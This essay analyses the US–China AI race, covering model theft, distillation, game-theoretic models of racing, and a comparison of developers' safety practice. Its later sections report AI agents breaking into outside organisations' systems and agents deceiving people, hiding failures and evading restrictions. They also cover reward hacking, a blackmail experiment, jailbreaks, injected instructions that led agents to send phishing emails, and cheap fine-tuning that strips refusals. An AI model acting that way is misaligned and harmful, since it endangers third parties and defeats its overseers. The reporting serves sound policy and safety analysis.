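Theft is the quickest way to lose a lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American developers was so poor that Chinese spies could infiltrate them almost trivially. He believed that a person could explain the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them. Stealing the weights of a finished model would be worse. A thief with a copy of an AI that could do AI research could start another intelligence explosion, and might take fewer precautions than the original developers, who would lose any months they had set aside for safety.

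Security may have improved since, though outsiders can't easily judge this. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which suggests both that the effort was real and that there were many problems to fix.

Distillation is slower than theft but easier to observe. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers as training data. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges in February 2026, roughly 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax. It also describes an alleged campaign by Alibaba, revealed in September, that involved 151 million exchanges.

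The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk draws on, estimated how much this helps. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. The institute calculated that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months for China, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured. The evidence behind the calculation is thin, and includes DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. But the calculation suggests that the lower end of the 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic hopes for is reasonable, if someone can stop the copying.

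American developers are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models go through before answering, because it is especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. However, ChinaTalk lists ways round the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

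Programming is the hardest skill to protect. When a model writes software, its user has to see the code and the model's steps, and a Chinese developer can check whether the code works by running it. Programming is also the skill that matters most for self-improvement, because most AI research is software work. In 2025 China seemed far behind in it. Clark told Congress that when Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another model, DeepSeek's newest achieved a median speedup of 8.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4 achieved 200 per cent. But ChinaTalk now considers coding by AI agents the area where China is closest to the United States.

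ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider just behind the leader meets less wind. Chinese developers learn from American ones in many ways besides distillation. They read about promising techniques and can buy training material cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price for it. The writer suspects that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

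This dependence gives Amodei a partial answer to the problem of arithmetic. If American developers hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers must wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap may hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, but perhaps by less than one would guess. If a 16-fold difference in computing power accounts for 13 months of the lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three, so halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months on this rough estimate.

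Delaying releases is the easiest way for a company to slow down, but it also helps safety the least. The company has longer to test a model before the public gets it. However, as ChinaTalk points out, the company's internal capabilities keep growing at the same speed, so alignment researchers get no extra time before the dangerous model exists. Unreleased models are also safe from distillation only while they stay secret, so the lead would depend even more on preventing theft.

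### Companies with an interest in the race

The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Wang and other technology executives had promoted this message for years. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat of Chinese domination in an essay against AI safety regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors (2026) criticise companies for promoting the story of a race for their own ends.

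Anthropic has interests too. It wants Washington to keep chips from its Chinese competitors and to punish those who copy its models. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed slowing down, his company was ahead of OpenAI commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam fears rules for a few large developers would let those companies write them and keep newcomers out. Le Pogam also has an interest, since he co-founded an AI start-up.

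People who benefit from an argument can still be right. People who want opposite policies also make the same argument about China: Andreessen used it to oppose regulation, while Amodei asks Congress to regulate companies like his own. It makes sense to rely more on claims that others can check. Epoch AI and the US government's testers have measured the American lead independently of Anthropic, though the government has its own reasons to report a large one. It is much harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's statements about how carefully it works and how well its new defences against copying perform. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee and let them publish most of what they find, which could make this easier.

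## Weighing a better winner against a more dangerous race

Racing makes the United States more likely to build superintelligence first, but it may also make losing control of it more likely. For someone who prefers an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, a short calculation shows how much extra danger a better chance of winning would justify.

### A worked example

Let *q* be the chance that the United States is first, and *L* the chance that whoever is first loses control. For now, suppose *L* is the same for both countries. An American-controlled superintelligence is worth 1 and losing control is worth 0. A Chinese-controlled superintelligence is worth *v*. If *v* is 0.9, Chinese control is nearly as good as American control. If *v* is 0, it is as bad as losing control, and if *v* is negative, it is worse. The expected value is then

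(1 − *L*) × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*).

The first bracket is the chance that somebody keeps control, and the second is the average value of the possible winners.

In an invented example, the United States has a 70 per cent chance of being first without racing, and *L* is 20 per cent. Racing raises that chance to 90 per cent and raises *L* by an unknown amount. If *v* is 0.5, not racing is worth 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68. Racing is worth (1 − *L*) × 0.95, which is more than 0.68 only if *L* is below about 28.4 per cent. Racing is therefore worth it only if it adds less than about 8.4 percentage points to *L*.

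| Value of Chinese control (*v*) | Racing pays if *L* stays below | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21.6% | 2% of that chance |
| 0.5 | 28.4% | 11% |
| 0 | 37.8% | 22% |
| −1 | 60% | 50% |

How much extra risk is worth accepting depends heavily on *v*. Someone who thinks Chinese control is only slightly worse than American control should accept almost no extra risk, while someone who thinks it is as bad as American control is good should accept a tripling of the risk. If *v* is below about −2.3, racing is better even if it makes losing control certain, because the expected value of not racing is negative.

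The right-hand column doesn't depend on the starting level of risk. Racing multiplies the second bracket by a fixed amount, so it is worthwhile as long as the first bracket doesn't shrink enough to cancel that gain. When *v* is 0.5, a country can lose just over a tenth of its chance of keeping control before racing stops being worthwhile. Someone who puts that chance at 80 per cent to begin with could accept a fall to 71.6 per cent, and someone who puts it at 20 per cent could accept a fall to 17.9 per cent.

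The pessimist has less at stake. If racing didn't reduce safety, it would gain the optimist 0.08 and the pessimist only 0.02. So people who expect to lose control are right that the winner's nationality matters less, but to show that racing is a mistake, they also need to show that it would reduce their small chance of keeping control by more than a tenth. That may not be hard to show, since for this pessimist it means adding just over two percentage points to the risk.

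A high risk of losing control matters much more if there is a way for nobody to build superintelligence. Suppose the two countries could agree not to build it, and the world would then be worth 0.6 on the same scale. The optimist would still prefer building, which is worth 0.68 even if the United States doesn't race. For the pessimist, building is worth less than 0.2 whether or not the United States races, so the agreement is far better. A high risk is therefore a strong reason for everyone to stop, but a much weaker reason for one country to let the other win.

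The risk of war makes racing less attractive. If racing also brought a 5 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control, the highest acceptable *L* in the example with *v* at 0.5 would fall from 28.4 to 24.7 per cent.

### If one country is safer than the other

When the risks differ, the expected value is *q* times the value of an American win plus (1 − *q*) times the value of a Chinese one, and each country's own risk reduces the value of its win. Suppose that without racing the risk is 20 per cent if the United States is first and 40 per cent if China is. With *v* still at 0.5, an American win is worth 0.8 and a Chinese win 0.3. If racing reduces both countries' chances of keeping control by the same proportion, the largest acceptable reduction is 13 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when the risks were equal. That limit changes fairly little, considering that China's risk has doubled.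 The American risk could rise to 30.7 per cent.

If the American risk is 40 per cent and the Chinese risk 20 per cent, the acceptable reduction falls to 7 per cent. If *v* is also 0.9, which still means preferring to live under American control, a Chinese win is worth 0.72 and an American one 0.6. The United States should then not race, even if racing adds no danger.

Racing could also erase an American safety advantage. Suppose the United States starts with a risk of 20 per cent and China with 40 per cent, but racing makes American developers as careless as Chinese ones. The expected value then falls from 0.65 to 0.57, even though the United States is much more likely to win.

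### How rivalry makes developers less careful

The example leaves open how much racing raises *L*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the risk as a result of competing teams' choices. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

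Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the worked example's terms, enmity is 1 − *v*. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

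If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The team in second place could overtake by dropping precautions, so the leader reduces its own until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. This supports the claim that a lead lets a team take more precautions, but how many more depends on how hostile the rivals are.

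The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the model's formulas, for capabilities ranging from 0 to 2. With this range, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
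| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams usually raise the risk. So does more information about teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak gambles by dropping precautions, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The race becomes safer as capability matters more relative to risk-taking. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team that gambles is unlikely to beat all the others.

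In the model, the race becomes more dangerous if each side has a lower opinion of the other's victory. For two fully informed teams, lowering *v* from 0.5 to 0 raises the chance of disaster from 23 to 42 per cent. The worked example left out this effect because it treated *v* and *L* as separate, so a lower opinion of Chinese control justified accepting more risk. The model doesn't cover people who think a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster.

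The model also implies that published comparisons of American and Chinese models could make the race more dangerous by showing how close it is. But secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that all teams are equally hostile to each other. Neither assumption is quite true of AI developers, so the percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but not how large the real risk is.

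### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Supporters of racing often say that holding back is pointless because the other country will race anyway. This is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this game on behalf of supporters of racing, then change its scores in three steps. They first lower the score for both countries racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely. This makes the dilemma worse but does not end it, since racing alone still scores higher than mutual restraint. They then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage, so a country whose rival holds back has nothing to gain by racing. Finally, they raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has its own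 benefits and may make war less likely.

The result is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each will go after a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. Likewise, each country now prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. The scores only rank the outcomes, so the conclusion depends on how good the reasons for changing the scores are. Counting the danger of catastrophe only when both countries race is also odd, since a country racing alone may be careless too.

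A model from RAND, an American research organisation, counts that danger whenever either country races. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*. Any racing imposes a cost *c* on both countries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

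(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is a country's gain from racing alone, which is its extra chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of being first. If *A* is 1, *B* is 0.5 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.1. If the shared cost is greater than 0.1, the game becomes a stag hunt. If it is smaller, both countries race and have the same even chance as if neither had raced, but they also bear the cost. In the worked example, racing raised America's chance of winning from 70 to 90 per cent. If China raced in response, much of that gain could disappear while the danger remained.

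Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. On that assumption, joining a rival's race adds no danger and is always worthwhile. They accept that in reality a second racer might add to the danger. If it does, joining is worthwhile only when the better chance of winning outweighs the added danger, and a country might do better not to race even if its rival is certain to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do when its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

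The RAND model also assumes that both governments see the same risks. If one thinks the danger is small, it will race whatever the other does, and the other then does best to race too. Trump has dismissed safety warnings, so this assumption may not hold in practice.

Governments can change their policies as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can then punish a rival for racing, which helps sustain cooperation if they can detect the racing and care enough about the future. But if the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Relative to the ordinary benefits of gradual progress, the temptation to race counts for about 19 times as much when each round has a 50 per cent chance of producing AGI as when the chance is 5 per cent. In Root's model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on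 the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China sabotage each other, and repeated play makes the competition worse. But he finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could still create conditions for cooperation.

### How much risk ends the dilemma, and how much trust replaces it

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, considers whether a country should build superintelligence alone after it and its rival have both paused. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a bad bet once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent. If the harm and the gain are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent.

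This helps explain a disagreement with Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes. Ash claims that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be right for someone who thought losing control would be at most as bad as winning would be good. One commenter on the essay defends a similar view, arguing that superintelligence might let the people in power live more or less forever, which would make winning extremely attractive to them.

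The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country that builds while its rival pauses can't lose to that rival. Losing matters when the rival might be secretly building during a pause. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the victim of a secret project would have no chance to retaliate.

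The essay's assumptions give an estimate of how much trust a pause needs. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each country has an even chance of winning the race if both build. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should keep to the pause unless it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly building is above 56 per cent. If losing the race is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. Fear of Chinese rule therefore means that a pause needs better inspections, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

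### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the more ambitious claim that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also show why racing is a mistake. The two assumptions they identify are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

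If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. First, China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Third, China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

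Katzke and Futerman also argue that only a very rapid jump in capability could produce such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with or interrupt slower progress. Control is also hardest during rapid jumps. A group with an unbeatable weapon could use it at home as well as abroad. They conclude that the race is a stag hunt in which rational governments would choose restraint.

The argument about war is the most persuasive part because it relies on the supporters' own assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage. The greater that advantage, the more reason a losing country has to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly started military conflicts, though players in a game have less to lose than governments.

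The argument about control is weaker. A rapid jump would be dangerous whichever country made it. In the worked example, a risk that both countries share doesn't change the fraction of its chance of keeping control that a country could give up before racing stopped being worthwhile. The shared risk is a good reason to prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, but a country that expects its rival to build it anyway needs to know how much its own racing would add to the danger.

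Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with its own survival would build. Restraint becomes the better choice only if an agreement brings the chance of China building below 10 per cent. So the two assumptions don't by themselves make racing self-defeating, because the better choice also depends on how well an agreement would work.

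They believe that even imperfect inspections would be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They give each country a score of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, their table gives it 2 and its rival 0. This contradicts their description of a stag hunt, so they probably swapped the two numbers. With the numbers swapped back, a country should hold back if it is at least 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. But they also say that governments see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, and a score of 0 hardly reflects that when an open race scores 1. If holding back while the rival races scores −10 instead, the confidence needed rises to 58 per cent.

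Inspectors would also have to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because it would need the largest data centres and would look different from most civilian AI work. They note that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use fewer chips. A harder problem is that companies already build their most capable models in huge data centres and sell them to the public, so a project that ended in superintelligence might look like an ordinary commercial one until quite late.

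Their argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner did. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead in a competition that it says has no finishing line. Such a lead could be valuable without threatening China so much that it would risk a war to end it. Katzke and Futerman object only to racing to superintelligence, which they distinguish from keeping a general technological advantage.

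## How American and Chinese developers compare on safety practice

No American or Chinese developer has built a superintelligence yet, so any comparison of how likely they are to lose control of one has to be based on how they handle their current models.

Outsiders can read developers' safety frameworks and the system cards that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They can see whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release, lets anyone else test, and admits to accidents. They can also read its alignment research and attack its released models to see how well the safeguards hold.

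Most of this evidence concerns what developers publish. A company might test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a good safety policy and drop it when a competitor gets close. Researchers can avoid this problem by trying to break the safeguards of released models. But these tests mostly measure whether a model will help a criminal, and a model that refuses could still escape its developer's control.

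### Safety frameworks

A safety framework usually sets out how a company looks for risks, what capability level would trigger stronger safeguards, and when the company would pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with one, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number had more than doubled that year. The frameworks vary considerably. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and a smaller company, Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others, while Nvidia emphasizes risks in particular fields rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

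Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it removed its pledge to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an assessment of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. The institute sent each company a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral.

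The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation. They published it in July 2025 and have since revised it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. "Red lines" mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines" mark early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The lines cover risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. Developers sort each model into a green, yellow or red zone, and a model in the red zone faces restrictions on both development and release.

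An American developer would find most of this familiar. But an American framework sets out what one company intends to do with its own models, whereas the Chinese document is mainly a template for others. Shanghai AI Laboratory did, however, test models against it for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with Concordia running the biological and chemical tests. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a way of using AI to patch the weaknesses that simulated attackers find.

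Z.ai went further than most Chinese companies in November 2026 when its staff wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia. Other Chinese companies have made promises too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries.

China Media Project objects that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety includes aims that freer societies would consider unsafe. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements. A Chinese company that reports a large safety effort may therefore be counting work on political compliance, which does nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

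### What Chinese developers publish about their models

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results it could match to a particular model for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

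The percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that published full tests of its best model and then released twelve smaller variants would score one in thirteen. SemiAnalysis also warned against treating the figures as a safety ranking, since a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it evaluates safety and stages attacks on its own models. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, which have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models but not necessarily for every small one.

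By this count, outsiders could check very little, at least until September. Several Chinese companies then changed their practice within weeks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and was the first major Chinese company to include independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also noted a new safety department at ByteDance.

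These changes are recent, and for some of them the only evidence is the company's word. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent said its internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 made hacking easier. The independent tests in the system card deserve more weight than that assurance.

American companies are still ahead of Chinese ones on outside testing. When CAISI, the US government's testing body, measured the capabilities of Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026, it used versions with their outer safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so the developers must have cooperated. In China, the state-affiliated institute CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Registering for an assessment is a weaker form of openness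 than handing over a model with its safeguards removed, though CAICT's programme may become more demanding.

Alignment research is harder to compare, because published papers show neither how many people a company employs on it nor whether its engineers use the results. Chinese researchers do study the same problems. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), produced at institutes in Beijing, is a set of tests for frontier risks. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic ingredients of a loss of control. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on rewarding coding agents reliably. It concluded that sustained training towards an imperfect goal inevitably produces reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

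### Accidents and who reports them

In 2026, American models repeatedly accessed systems their developers had not meant them to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The same month, Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Australian government later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

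No Chinese developer has admitted to anything comparable. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews Chinese companies' technical papers for such cases. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed the company's internal systems, but none that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation.

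Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suspects that Chinese developers' silence explains part of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accidents although no comprehensive federal rule required it. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many Chinese developers have no policy to protect whistleblowers. Even companies that want to disclose more may find it difficult. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

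But disclosure by developers can't be the whole explanation, because victims can also report break-ins. Hugging Face announced the July break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the Australian case, the government also made the announcement that The Indian Express reported. If Chinese agents were breaking into foreign companies just as often, some of those companies would probably have noticed. They might not know whose model was responsible, though, and a victim inside China might tell only the government.

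In October, researchers said that agents linked to Tencent's cloud service had sought information from a mapping service owned by Alibaba. Tencent acknowledged unintended web browsing by agents it was using to test other companies' models, but said that its own Hunyuan models were not involved and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

The number of accidental break-ins also depends on ability, because a model that is worse at breaking into networks will cause fewer of them even if its developer is careless. The security firm Irregular ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

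The American accidents suggest that developers contained their agents poorly but were somewhat honest about it. If a company learns of an attack by its agents only after the victim announces it, the company was not monitoring them closely enough. But the accidents don't show that Chinese companies contain their agents any better. Chinese developers may have the same problem when their models become as capable, though by then they will have had the chance to learn from what the Americans published.

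### Tests of the released models

CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The testers tried to jailbreak the models by wording forbidden requests so that the models would answer them anyway. CAISI reported that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a job. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulated environment.

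Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put the model in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which worked. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model eventually succeeded, sooner than against the American models but later than against other Chinese ones.

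GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on browser software and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either, though Moonshot has since released a model with weaker hacking skills.

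When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also reported GLM-5.2's good results, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to embarrass Chinese companies, and Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests in which a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.

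A more serious problem is that CAISI tested the two countries' models under different conditions. It used the American models through their companies' online services, with all the filters applied to public users, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own computers without adding any filters. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but a poorer test of how carefully Z.ai trains its models or runs its own service. CAISI warns that the results might have been different on that service.

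Concordia, a Chinese organisation, monitors the risks of model families from both countries. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were among the safest, with risk scores that stayed low over a year. The cyber, biological and chemical risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. xAI's Grok showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. The contrast between Grok and the other two American families makes it hard to speak of a single American standard.

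### Why open weights change which safeguards work

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most powerful models private. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, acknowledge that a developer gives up a lot of protection by publishing the weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After anyone can download the weights |
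|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customers are | Can keep out dangerous users | No longer possible |
| Filters on questions and answers | Can block misuse that the model would allow | Users can run the model without them |
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a jailbreak succeeds | A little further training can undo it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model knows | Lasts best, but users can supply the missing material |
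| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Takes effect for everyone | Old copies stay in use |

Removing a model's refusals takes little work. An attacker needs only a small number of harmful examples for the extra training, and can ask the model to write them. One skilled team can then publish the altered model for people with no skill to use. Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge after training, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid even leading methods.

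The remaining option is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Studies suggest that this resists later tampering far better than repairs to a finished model, since a model cannot be made to recall what it never learned. Tencent took this approach with Hy4, leaving out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems while keeping material on finding and fixing flaws. But users can still give the model the missing information, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities.

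Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but they can delay publication. Z.ai postponed GLM-5.3's launch by two weeks for extra safety tests and let vetted security companies examine the model before it published the weights. The weights were still not safe to publish. Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, and Anthropic, a competitor, found that fairly simple techniques bypassed its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, close to the 14 per cent for Mythos, a model Anthropic restricts because of its hacking abilities.

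Tse and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to publish a model's weights should set a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous. They also defend open release, partly because it lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Some alignment and interpretability research needs a model's weights, which customers of a closed service don't get. Chinese developers' open releases may therefore help researchers everywhere understand AI systems while making those systems easier to misuse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that defenders have only a short time before today's best hacking abilities may be available without the same safeguards.

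### Whether censorship teaches deception

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects or give slanted answers about them. Some people fear that this makes the models more deceptive in general. A model that learns to hide what it knows about the 1989 massacre in Beijing might learn that misleading users is acceptable, and might later mislead its developers about its own goals.

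The idea is plausible, because Betley and colleagues showed that training a model narrowly on insecure code can change its conduct on unrelated subjects. There is also evidence that political training affects more than refusals. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. An audit of DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's reasoning but was omitted or reworded in its final answer.

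None of this shows that the habit spreads. Refusing to discuss a subject is not lying, and American models also withhold things they know, such as how to make a nerve agent. DeepSeek's misleading political answers go beyond refusal, but the model may just be repeating the point of view it learned from its training material. The audit is also mixed evidence, because the model concealed something from the user but anyone reading its reasoning could see what it had left out. Developers would have more reason to worry if training made the reasoning misleading as well.

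If censorship were an important cause of deception, Chinese models should deceive more than American ones of similar ability. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. But the American models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment behaved badly without any training in Chinese censorship, and researchers do not appear to have found that Chinese models are unusually deceptive for their level of ability. These comparisons are crude, because models differ in many ways besides their politics. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, only one of them to censor, and then test both for deception on non-political subjects. Until such an experiment produces convincing evidence, the idea that censorship causes deception remains a reasonable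 hypothesis, but it is a weak reason to expect China to lose control of its AI.

### From misuse to loss of control

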